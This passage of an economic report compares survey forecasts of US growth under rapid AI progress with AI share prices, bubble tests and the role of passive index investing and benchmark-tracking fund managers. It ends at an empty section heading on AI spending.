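People might forecast low growth because they doubt AGI will arrive or because they doubt it would change much. To separate these reasons, Karger and colleagues asked people for one forecast, then for another assuming rapid AI progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and fewer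 than 150 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

The respondents chose between three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms paralegals and clerical workers, and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the book's contract. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

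The rapid scenario is close to AGI as this report defines it, but also includes capable robots. On average, economists gave it a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. Their main forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

When told to assume rapid progress, the economists raised their forecast for 2025–2029 only to 3.3%. That is a weak test of the AI's effect, because the scenario only requires the AI to exist by 2030, after those five years end. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test, because companies would have had about fifteen years to use the AI by then.

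| Group | US growth, 2045–2049 | Assuming rapid progress | Range from 10th to 90th percentile, assuming rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

At 3.5% annual growth, the economy would still take twenty years to double, so the typical economist in this survey doubts explosive growth even if machines were better than people at most things. Raising that economist's odds of rapid progress from 14% to 100% would add only about one percentage point to the growth forecast.

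Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had instead argued in 2025 that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI. The survey team included Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have both written about very fast growth, so its questions were not written only by sceptics.

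These forecasts are medians, which can hide a small chance of extreme growth. Someone who saw a 14% chance of 30% growth could still give a median forecast of 2.5%. The ranges suggest that few economists saw such a chance. Even with rapid AI progress, the typical economist saw only about a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives roughly a 1.4% chance of both. AI experts considered extreme growth more likely, and some forecast growth well above 10%.

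None of the groups consisted of professional investors, but the results reached them. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, written for the investment research company's clients, praised the study for cutting through "breathless predictions" of 30% growth. An investor who agreed with the economists could think AGI fairly likely and still hold ordinary long-term bonds. So if a bank's report assumes conventional growth, that is poor evidence that its staff dismiss AGI.

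### The forecasters' reasons and the replies

Economists most often explained their low forecasts by saying that new technologies take time to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes a related pattern, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on reorganising and measured gains come later.

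Someone who expects explosive growth can reply that AI, unlike electricity, could help companies adopt it. AI that can do nearly all office work could redesign a company's procedures, write the software to connect its systems and train its staff. This argument is strong for work done on computers but weaker for hospitals or building sites, where law, liability and customers' trust also affect how quickly AI is adopted. The survey's instructions reminded respondents that these factors could delay adoption.

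Economists also cited bottlenecks, including shortages of energy, chips and data centres. A more general problem, which economists associate with William Baumol, is that as some things become cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the things that remain expensive. If AI made half of all work free but people still needed the other half in the same proportions, output could at most double, however good the AI became. That limit disappears if machines can also do the other half. The rapid scenario already includes robots that can assist in any home or factory, so economists who accept it need a further bottleneck, such as land, minerals or a preference for human carers.

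The historical record is probably the strongest evidence against explosive growth. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The economists' main forecast implies an acceleration about half as large by 2030, and a similar one by 2050. Their critics say that earlier technologies are a poor guide because none could take over research into its own successors. No economy has yet had a technology that can, so the disagreement depends on how far each side trusts the models.

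Some economists also expected other forces to offset part of AI's gains, including trade wars, climate change, ageing and lower immigration. In the rapid scenario, they worried about many people leaving work, social unrest and even threats to human survival. AGI would then arrive alongside poor growth, and an investor who bet on a boom could lose money despite being right about the technology.

Institutional caution may lower official forecasts further. The CBO assumes that current laws generally stay the same, and its February 2026 forecast used economic developments only up to 3 December 2025. Congress uses the CBO's numbers to judge the cost of its bills. If the CBO assumed growth of 20%, almost any tax cut would look affordable, and the forecast would be very hard to defend if AGI came late. But caution is unlikely to explain the survey results, because those respondents did not have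 to publish budget forecasts.

One superforecaster with a record of accurate forecasts expects explosive growth. On the blog Bayesian Investor, this forecaster reports giving rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%, and forecasting US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times larger. Other superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13% chance on average, and the survey's results can't establish who is right.

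### The latest American figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios reported that AI investment was among the reasons for the upward revision. The IMF had forecast 2.3% for the whole year, but growth in one quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

Output per hour is a better sign of whether AI is doing people's work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares average growth of about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 with 2.4% since 2022, and argues that there is too little data to attribute the increase to AI. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*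 that AI has had only small effects on national productivity so far. They think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI, and note that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

In July 2026 Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, told the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that perhaps 10% of companies had worked out how to get large gains from AI. He said most had not adopted it widely, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. He therefore expected further gains even if the models stopped improving. He forecast that productivity growth would rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and rejected the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

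## Can high AI share prices fit with ordinary growth forecasts?

High AI share prices can fit with ordinary growth forecasts. Companies can earn far more without the economy growing faster if they spend less on wages, take business from rivals or sell more abroad. Investors might also pay high prices because they see a small chance of an enormous payoff, accept lower returns than usual, or are mistaken. Some may buy AI shares to protect themselves in case AI reduces their own incomes.

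AI shares have risen far more than the economy has grown. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that seven companies have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half. Those seven account for roughly two-fifths of the market's gain. Furman also estimates, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, that data-centre spending and share gains together raised output by only about 0.6%, largely because companies import most of the equipment. That estimate leaves out productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are only beginning to appear.

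Growth also seems to be slowing from 4.3% in the third quarter. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

### How much extra profit the prices need

Suppose AI has added $20 trillion to the value of listed companies, and investors pay $25 for every $1 of yearly profit. The companies then need $20 trillion ÷ 25 = $800 billion a year in extra profit, or about 2.5% of US output.

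The money could come from four sources. The table assumes that employees' pay is about half of US output and that companies' after-tax profits are about a tenth.

| Source of the profit | What $800 billion a year amounts to | Does it need faster growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | About 5% of US employees' pay | No |
| Other US companies | About a quarter of all US after-tax profits | No |
| Sales abroad | About 1% of output outside the United States | No |
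| Growth | An economy 25% larger, if owners keep a tenth of the extra output as profit | Yes |

Sales abroad would add something to US output where companies record them as exports, but the world economy would not have to grow faster.

Even if all the profit came from growth, the economy would not need to grow explosively. Growing about 2.3 percentage points a year faster would make it 25% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. An economy that usually grows by 2% a year would then grow by a little over 4%, which is more than twice the Congressional Budget Office's forecast but far below 20%.

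The companies need more profit if it arrives later. A buyer who wants an 8% annual return and expects to wait five years needs their $20 trillion market value to grow to about $29 trillion. At the same price per dollar of profit, the companies would then need almost $1.2 trillion in annual profit, or about 3% of US output by that time if growth and inflation continue at their usual rates.

Goldman Sachs made a similar comparison with real figures in November 2025. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that companies involved in the AI boom or close to it had gained more than $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT's launch. The bank's analysts estimated that AI would bring owners of capital in the US extra income worth $8 trillion in today's money. Their plausible range was $5 trillion to $19 trillion, which puts the market's gain at the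 very top.

Some of that gain probably had little to do with AI, since the hyperscalers also sell advertising, groceries and office software. But chipmakers and private AI laboratories, which depend much more on AI, together gained more than $8 trillion.

### Profit from workers, rivals and foreign customers

AI companies can take profit from elsewhere in the economy if they charge for work that people or other companies used to do and competition doesn't force them to pass all the savings on to customers. For example, a bank that replaces some of its support staff with AI might pay half the savings to the AI provider and keep the rest. Output hardly changes, but profits rise and wages fall.

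Recent figures show that profits can jump in an ordinary economy. In an early estimate, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) reported that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, at an annual rate, in the second quarter of 2026. This three-month increase is half of the $800 billion, yet real growth in the same quarter was only 2.2% a year (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The jump is weak evidence about AI, because it covers every industry and came while prices were rising at almost 6% a year.

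Foreign customers could supply much of the profit. Goldman's $8 trillion leaves out profits earned across borders, according to investingLive's *Goldman see AI investmnt sustainable, future productivity gains far outweigh current capex* (2025). The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so similar gains elsewhere would be worth roughly another $24 trillion. American AI companies would have to capture a little under half of that to fill the $11 trillion gap between Goldman's central estimate and the market's gain. That seems a lot, because many countries may adopt AI slowly and Chinese companies sell cheaper models.

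This explanation would fail if AI prices and profit margins fell while wages and other companies' profits held up, because customers would then be keeping the gains. Furman's figures are already evidence against one version of it, in which investors expect AI companies to take most of their profit from other listed companies. If investors expected that, it would be odd for the rest of the market to have risen by half. Some exposed companies' shares have fallen, but the market as a whole has not.

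An investor who buys AI shares for this reason does not have to expect AGI, because a good coding assistant and a good customer-service program might be enough to take 5% of the wage bill.

### A small chance of an enormous payoff

A small chance of AGI barely changes a median growth forecast, but it can raise share prices a lot because they depend on the average of all possible outcomes.

Goldman's figures can show how large the chance would have to be. The $8 trillion estimate excludes any breakthrough towards AGI, as investingLive notes. Suppose AGI would instead make the AI boom worth $100 trillion to shareholders in today's money. The probability p that raises the average to $19 trillion comes from:

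p × 100 + (1 − p) × 8 = 19

This gives p = 12%. The payoff is a guess, so this probability is also a guess. It falls to 6% if the payoff is $200 trillion and rises to 26% if the payoff is $50 trillion.

This explanation also works only if today's shareholders receive much of the gain from AGI. AGI might come from a company that doesn't exist yet, competition might pass most of the gain to customers, or governments might tax it away. An investor who expected any of these would pay much less for AI shares than one who thought AGI equally likely but expected shareholders to benefit.

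Option prices could help test whether a small chance of AGI supports AI share prices. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an option to buy Nvidia at five times today's price pays off only if the shares rise more than fivefold. If it does, such options should cost more than the shares' ordinary ups and downs would justify. Lower prices would count against this explanation, at least for AGI within two or three years, since few listed options last longer.

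### Lower discount rates

Investors may simply be willing to accept lower returns. For a company that pays out all its profit, with profit growing at a steady rate g forever, a buyer who wants a yearly return of r will pay:

price ÷ yearly profit = 1 ÷ (r − g)

If r, the return investors want, is 8% and g is 4%, the buyer pays 25 times profit, and a $20 trillion gain needs $800 billion a year in profit to support it. If r falls to 7%, the buyer pays 33 times profit, and $600 billion a year is enough.

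Investors want a return equal to the interest on a safe bond plus a premium for risk. Falling safe rates can't explain the boom, because real interest rates have risen by several points since 2021. Furman expects the boom itself to push them higher, since the Federal Reserve raises rates when extra demand threatens to increase inflation. A fall in rates would also have lifted most shares, rather than lifting seven companies far above the others. The explanation therefore works only if investors demand an unusually small premium for the risk of holding AI shares.

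*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a 2009 model by Pástor and Veronesi in which the risk premium can rise as a technology spreads. At first, the technology's failure would hurt only a few companies, so investors can spread the risk and ask for little extra return. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, they can no longer diversify the risk away, and they demand more. Share prices can then fall even though the technology works. AI companies already make up so much of the stock market that their investors should now be demanding a large premium. A small premium is therefore hard to explain, unless AI shares pay best when investors badly need the money.

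### AI shares as insurance against AI

Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* describes such a case. In its model, a typical household lives on wages and investments, while a separate group of AI owners holds private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that are not yet listed or don't yet exist. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. If one happens, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

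AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poorest. People buy fire insurance even though it costs more than the average payout, and the household overpays for AI shares for the same reason. Private AI capital would be better insurance, but the household can't buy it, so it bids up the price of listed shares instead.

The model's main equation gives a share's price-dividend ratio, which is its price for each $1 of yearly dividends:

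P/D = A ÷ (1 − A)

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × W × Γ]

- β is the household's patience, set at 0.96, and g is ordinary growth, set at 2%.
- γ is its aversion to risk, set at 4.
- p is the yearly chance of a leap, and ξ is the chance that a leap kills everyone.
- W is the value of a dollar after a leap compared with a dollar without one. It equals the household's consumption after the leap, as a fraction of what it would otherwise have been, raised to the power −γ.
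- Γ is the number of times a share's dividends multiply in a leap, apart from ordinary growth.

Take a 1% yearly chance of a leap and no chance of extinction. For shares outside AI, whose dividends rise by 20% in a leap, the steps are:

1. β(1 + g)^(1−γ) = 0.96 × 1.02^(−3) = 0.905
2. W = 0.75^(−4) = 3.16
3. The square bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.028
4. A = 0.905 × 1.028 = 0.930, so P/D is about 13.3

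For AI shares, Γ is 3.2 in the first leap. The equation is only approximate here because it assumes that AI companies can also more than double their share of all dividends in every later leap, which is impossible once that share passes one half. The exact calculation gives a ratio of 26.5, twice the ratio for other shares. Without any chance of a leap, both ratios would be about 9.5. A 1% yearly chance of a leap adds up to roughly 10% over a decade, so the household doesn't have to think a leap is likely.

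In the model, almost all of the premium comes from the household being unable to buy private AI capital. If it could own its full share of that capital, its consumption would rise by 50% in a leap instead of falling by 25%, and an extra dollar would then be worth only 20 cents to it. The ratios would be about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for the rest.

Fear of poverty thus raises the price of AI shares, but the risk of extinction lowers it because investors would not be alive to spend the dividends. If one in five leaps killed everyone, the ratio for AI shares would fall from 26.5 to 20.5.

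Chen wrote only the preface and most of an appendix. AI agents wrote the rest, and Chen corrected a handful of errors by hand. Chen warns in the preface that a later result, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. That error does not affect the share prices above, which follow from the equation.

The model is better at showing that fear could raise AI share prices than at measuring by how much. Its ratios are low compared with the postwar US market average of about 30, so only the gap between AI shares and other shares is informative. The results also depend heavily on the inputs. In a harsher version, where a leap multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's own, AI shares become so valuable as insurance that no finite price balances supply and demand.

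There is little direct evidence that investors buy AI shares as insurance. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but attributes part of that to faster profit growth. The model also describes a household protecting its own income, whereas a pension fund manager invests other people's money and may never consider whether AI threatens those people's jobs.

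Anthropic's stock market debut could test the idea. The company listed in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026). When ordinary investors can buy AI capital that was previously private, the insurance premium on older AI shares should shrink. AI shares were falling at the time, but investors had other reasons to sell, including worries about data-centre spending. A promise of government payments to people who lose their livelihoods would be a cleaner test. In the model, such payments make AI shares less valuable as insurance, so if prices did not fall after a credible promise, fear probably had not raised them.

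### Mispricing

Investors may have overpaid for a technology that works. Goldman's analysts noted that this happened in the 1920s and 1990s, and described two errors that could cause it again. Investors may value chip designers, model builders and cloud companies as if each will win, although they can't all collect the same customer's money. They may also assume that early profits will last, when competition usually erodes them.

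Proving that shares are too expensive requires a forecast of profits, and the forecasts differ widely. Pringle (2026), in *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*, reports that Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, expects AI revenue of $660 billion in 2030 but thinks the industry will need almost $780 billion to cover its costs and satisfy investors. The Swiss bank UBS expects revenue of more than $3.1 trillion that year, almost five times Zandi's forecast. The two may define AI revenue differently, but an investor could cite UBS to justify buying or Zandi to justify selling.

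Years of rising profits at the most expensive companies would be evidence against mispricing. Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter already provides some, and Wang and Chen cite it as a sign that the boom is not pure fantasy. But that revenue comes from other companies' spending, which would not last if those companies failed to profit from the chips.

### Formal tests for a bubble

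Statistical tests for bubbles try to avoid the need for a profit forecast by studying the path of prices. In economic theory, buyers pay the unjustified part of a bubble's price only because they expect to sell for more. To keep its holders satisfied, that part must grow at the return they require, year after year. The tests therefore look for periods of explosive growth, using a relationship of this kind:

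price today = δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ is 1, the price moves randomly, with no tendency to accelerate, but if δ is above 1, each gain tends to lead to a larger one.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes a set of such tests for AI shares but does not run them. Wang and Chen would combine them with estimates of profits, measures of hype and checks on whether data centres pay for themselves. They conclude from a review of other people's evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see most risk in private laboratories, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and least in the leading suppliers of AI infrastructure.

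Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the hedging model's author, ran tests on AI shares. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* first shows that a widely used test can mistake a new technology for a bubble. When a technology raises profit growth for some years and then fades, the justified share price itself rises explosively for a while. In simulations of such a technology without a bubble, the test wrongly found one in 93% of cases when applied to prices, and in every case when applied to price-dividend ratios.

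Chen and colleagues therefore estimated how the Nasdaq index had moved with technology investment, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019. They used that relationship to predict prices for 2020 to 2025, then tested the gap between actual and predicted prices for signs of a bubble. The test statistic was −0.275, below the 1.810 threshold for even weak evidence of one. Actual prices averaged about 17% below the predictions. A similar adjustment for individual companies removed the signs of a bubble in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, but not in Tesla or Apple.

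The adjustment could also hide a bubble. In the estimated relationship, each 1% rise in technology investment raises the predicted index by about 2.1%. If overexcited investors finance too many data centres, the extra spending makes high share prices look justified. The researchers acknowledge that their result can't rule out this kind of bubble.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adjusted for large changes in volatility, which can also produce false alarms, but not for technology. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, but they did find one in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024. They also found bubbles that began in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in September 2025, and in Alphabet and the memory maker Micron that October, and were still going when the data ended in early 2026. In the period since 2022, six of the twelve companies they studied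 passed the threshold for explosive prices, when about one would be expected by chance.

The two studies agree about the Nasdaq index but disagree about Nvidia and Alphabet, probably because Chen and colleagues account for each company's revenue and research spending, while Sarkar and Wells look only at prices. Neither study covers the autumn 2026 sell-off, when, according to Landymore, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of value in one day. That fall could mean that a bubble was deflating, or that investors had learned something new about Google's advertising.

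A bubble test cannot settle whether investors expect AGI. If technology investment, patents and productivity fully explain share prices, that would rule out a bubble, but investors may be paying only for ordinary technological progress. Explosive price growth could also come from investors raising their odds of AGI. If those odds rose from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 8%, the part of the price that depended on AGI would double each time, and a test could misclassify a reasonable change of mind as a bubble.

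## How much of the money in AI shares reflects a belief at all?

At least a third of the money in the largest American AI companies follows an index, so its owners don't need an opinion about AI. Much of the rest is run by managers who choose which shares to buy but risk losing clients if their holdings differ greatly from an index. A fund can therefore own billions of dollars of AI shares even if its manager expects them to fall.

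### The weight of AI companies in share indices

The S&P 500 index weights about 500 large American companies by market value, so a company worth ten times as much as another counts ten times as much. RBC Wealth Management's *The ‘Great Narrowing’* shows that the ten largest made up around 18% to 23% of the index between 1990 and 2015, and a record 40.7% at the end of 2025.

Sources give different figures for the share since then. Chase's *The ‘Magnificent Seven’ effect* (2026) gives about 38% for 30 June 2026, ten points above the share of the dotcom era's leaders. Two weeks later, Greenberg (2026), in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, gave 43% and called it a record. They may be counting differently, since Alphabet, for example, has two classes of shares in the index.

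The ten largest companies are only a rough stand-in for AI shares. So are the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), which include a carmaker and leave out chipmakers such as Broadcom and Micron. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn put the seven at just over 30% of the S&P 500 in late June, after they had lost about $3 trillion in value in a month.

| Measure | End of 2022 | Latest |
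|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 25% | 38% to 43% (mid-2026) |
| Magnificent Seven's share of the S&P 500 | About 20% | Just over 30% (June 2026) |
| Magnificent Seven's share of a broad world index | About 11% | About 20% (mid-2026, estimated) |
| Index funds' share of US long-term fund assets | A little under half | About 51% (end of 2024) |

The world estimate assumes American shares make up a little under two-thirds of the index. Including Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would add a few percentage points.

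The 2026 weights predate the worst of the autumn sell-off. If the seven had started at 32% of the S&P 500 and fallen by a quarter while everything else stayed flat, their weight would have dropped to 26%, but the fall would not have required an index fund to sell any shares.

### How a pension contribution buys AI shares

Many British employees save through a workplace pension and never choose a fund. Suppose one of them pays in £100, and the scheme puts all of it into a fund that tracks the S&P 500:

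1. The fund company divides the money by index weight. With the Magnificent Seven at 30%, it spends £30 on them and £70 on everything else.
2. The seven then double in price while other shares stay flat. The employee now has £130, of which £60, or 46%, is in the seven.
3. The fund company does nothing, because its holdings still match the index.
4. The employee pays in another £100, and this time £46 goes to the seven.

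Nobody here has made a judgement about AI. The employee made no choice, the fund company followed a formula, and the pension's trustees probably picked an index fund because it was cheap and hard to beat.

An index fund buys the same fraction of every company in the index, whatever prices do. The rise from £30 to £46 therefore doesn't mean that the fund is chasing winners. Each AI share now costs twice as much, so the £46 buys fewer of them than the £30 did. This is relevant to whether index funds push up AI shares in particular.

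Index funds also have to buy a newly listed company's shares when their index adds it. The Nasdaq-100 added SpaceX in 2026, and other indexes may add Anthropic after it lists. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) has a special feature on the risks from large listings and passive investing (following an index).

Index funds hold about half of American fund assets but a smaller part of the stock market, because many shares are held outside funds. Pension schemes and other large investors also track indices privately. *The Passive Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is* (2024), by Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon, estimates total passive ownership from trading on days when indices change their members and every tracker has to trade. It finds that passive investors owned at least 33.5% of the American stock market in 2021, compared with about 15% for index funds alone. The share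 has probably risen since.

### Whether the flows raise prices

In the textbook view, buying that isn't based on a view of what shares are worth should barely move prices. If index funds push a share's price above what future profits justify, better-informed investors sell to them until the price comes back down.

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen challenged this in 2021 with the "inelastic markets hypothesis". They argued that few large investors are free to sell in this way, because most follow rules about how much to keep in shares. As a simplified example, suppose funds own all the shares in an economy, and each must keep 80% of its money in shares and 20% in bonds and cash. Together they hold $80 of shares and $20 of bonds and cash.

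Savers now pay in $1.25, of which the funds want to spend $1 on shares. Only the funds own shares, so they bid against one another and the $1.25 stays among them as cash. Their bonds and cash now come to $21.25. Shares will be 80% of the total only when they are worth four times that, or $85, so the $1 meant for shares raises their value by $5.

Gabaix and Koijen's estimate from real data was also about $5. They used quarterly figures on which groups of American investors bought and sold shares. They removed the part of each group's buying that moved with everyone else's, hoping to be left with decisions unrelated to economic news. They then measured how much the whole market moved with the remaining buying.

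Critics doubt that this method fully separates the effect of buying from the effect of news. If one large group of investors learns early that profits will rise and buys, the price may go up because of the profits, but this method would count that rise as an effect of the purchase. The simplified case also leaves out sellers who follow no fixed rule, such as companies that issue new shares when prices are high and hedge funds that bet on a fall. Their selling may make the effect fade over the years.

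Additions to the S&P 500 offer some evidence for the textbook view. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022) that a company's shares gained an average of 7.4% from joining the index in the 1990s but less than 1% in the 2010s, even though far more money tracked the index by then. This doesn't refute Gabaix and Koijen, whose estimate is for the stock market as a whole. An investor who finds one company too expensive can buy a similar one, but there is no close substitute for shares in general.

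Neither result explains why AI shares rose so much more than others, since index funds buy the same fraction of every company. *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, by Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, offers a possible reason. When index funds' buying pushes up a very large company's share price, the price also swings by larger amounts, which makes the shares riskier to bet against. Investors who think they are overpriced therefore bet against them less, and more of the rise remains. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest companies in the S&P 500 gained most after money flowed into index funds.

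*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (2025), by Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche, estimates that when some investors stop reacting to prices, the others trade more aggressively but make up for only about two-thirds of the change. It found that the growth of passive investing over twenty years had made demand for individual shares about 11% less sensitive to price. That is a modest effect beside the more than threefold rise in the largest technology companies.

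Passive flows may also add less to demand for AI shares than they appear to, because much of the money entering index funds comes from active funds that already owned AI shares. A saver who moves £100 from an active fund with 25% in AI shares to an index fund with 35% adds only £10 to demand for them. Passive flows have probably raised AI share prices somewhat, which would make estimates of the odds of AGI based on those prices too high. But the flows are unlikely to account for most of the rise in prices.

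### Why managers own shares they think are overpriced

Active managers choose their own shares, but their clients still compare the results with an index. Suppose AI companies are 35% of the index and a sceptical manager keeps them at 25% of the fund. Over the next year AI shares return 45% and everything else returns 5%:

- index: 0.35 × 45% + 0.65 × 5% = 19%
- fund: 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 5% = 15%

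The fund lags the index by 4 points, which is the 10-point difference in weight multiplied by the 40-point difference in returns. Three such years would leave the client with almost 10% less than an index fund, before fees. If AI shares then did 40 points worse than the rest, the fund would beat the index by 4 points, but some clients might have left by then.

Before 2023, avoiding the largest companies was much less of a risk to an investor's career. RBC Wealth Management found that a version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight beat the ordinary index by roughly 1.5% a year from 2003 through 2022. By June 2026, semiconductor companies had supplied nearly two-thirds of the S&P 500's gain that year, according to Dan Taylor of the investment company Man Group.

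Many clients also limit tracking error, which measures how much the gap between a fund's return and the index's varies from year to year. If the difference in return between AI shares and the rest typically varies by 20 points a year, a fund that is 10 points underweight in AI shares has a tracking error of about 2 points from that bet alone. If the market becomes more turbulent and the 20 points become 40, the tracking error doubles to 4 points. A manager whose limit is 3 points then has to reduce the underweight to 7.5 points by buying AI shares worth 2.5% of the fund, even if the manager's opinion of AI is unchanged or has worsened.

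Rules can also stop managers from buying as much of a company as they would like. In an American fund that calls itself diversified, the holdings that each exceed 5% of assets can, broadly, add up to no more than a quarter of its assets. Morningstar's *Stock market concentration has surpassed its 1930s peak* notes that many funds have had to register as "nondiversified", and that even broad index funds may breach the requirements. A manager who stays within the limit may hold less Nvidia than the index does, even if they think it is the best company in the world.

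### Dismissed managers and hidden AI exposure

In November 2026, fund managers complained to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that pension trustees had replaced them for avoiding big American technology companies. Hedgeweek's *FCA warns pension trustees against judging fund managers solely on returns*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the managers had diversified, fallen behind rivals with more technology shares, and argued in vain that they were protecting clients from having too much money in a few companies. Some managers had similar experiences before the dotcom crash of 2000.

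The complaints came just after the Nasdaq 100 entered a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20% from a peak. A Financial Times commentary summarised by the Chinese site CFi.CN describes well-known British managers of global shares who held relatively few chipmakers and hyperscalers. Some of their funds had trailed the index for three years and then beaten it over the latest three months.

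These accounts come mostly from the managers, who would rather blame their dismissal on caution than on poor choices elsewhere in the portfolio. The reports also don't say how many managers lost their mandates. But a few dismissals could influence many other managers, since they know why their competitors lose clients.

The FCA plans to remind trustees to judge managers against their stated objectives and strategy, and to consider risk, service and cost as well as returns. If trustees do this, sceptical managers will find it easier to stay underweight, and their holdings will better reflect what they think.

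Another regulator had already warned trustees that they might be more exposed to AI than they realised. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace schemes, published its guidance on 22 October, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026). Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reports that the regulator wants trustees to add up direct and indirect exposure across the whole portfolio instead of checking each fund separately. The regulator also expects them to test the portfolio against a severe but plausible market fall and check whether assets that normally move separately would drop together. It wants them to question their advisers and then act in proportion to the scheme's circumstances, which need not mean selling.

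A scheme might, for instance, own a world index fund, bonds issued by Amazon and Meta, and a property fund full of data centres. Each holding looks like ordinary diversification, and a different manager may have picked each one. If the trustees have never added up the AI exposure across these holdings, the total cannot reflect a considered view on AI.

### What holdings can still show

The difference between what a manager holds and what they would hold with no opinion is a better guide to their beliefs than the total holding. Suppose two funds each manage £10 billion. The first has £2.5 billion in AI shares, but these make up 35% of its benchmark, so a neutral manager would hold £3.5 billion. The second invests for dividends and has only £1 billion in AI shares, but these make up just 5% of its benchmark, so a neutral manager would hold £500 million. The first manager is therefore the sceptic,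 despite holding more AI shares, while the second is betting £500 million on AI.

For the same reason, survey answers about being overweight or underweight, such as the net 12% that John reported for technology in November, are more useful than totals. A fund may still depart from its benchmark because of diversification rules or its style, so a change in one manager's position is better evidence of belief than the position's size, if the rules and risk limits have stayed the same.

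Investors without a benchmark have fewer reasons to hold AI investments they don't believe in. A hedge fund that owns Nvidia chose to, and so did a rich family that bought a stake in a private laboratory. But in the autumn sell-off, hedge funds took five trading days to undo all the net purchases of AI shares they had made since the start of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*. They may still have owned AI shares bought earlier, and lenders or internal risk limits may have forced some of the sales. Even so, purchases reversed that quickly are poor evidence of a firm belief about what AI will do by 2030.

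People who simply hold the index may still expect AGI. An investor who is sure that AGI is coming might not know whether OpenAI, Google or a company nobody has heard of will profit from it, and an index fund will own part of most winners once they are listed and large enough. The investor might also think that AGI is already priced in. Nearly a third of an S&P 500 fund is in seven technology companies, so someone who expects AGI may see no need to trade.

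## Why do some investors think the AI spending will not pay?

Most investors who doubt that AI spending will pay accept that AI is useful. Some think customers won't pay enough for it. Others think competition will pass the gains to customers, or that the chips will be out of date before the revenue arrives. An investor can hold any of these views and still expect AGI.

### What the companies are spending

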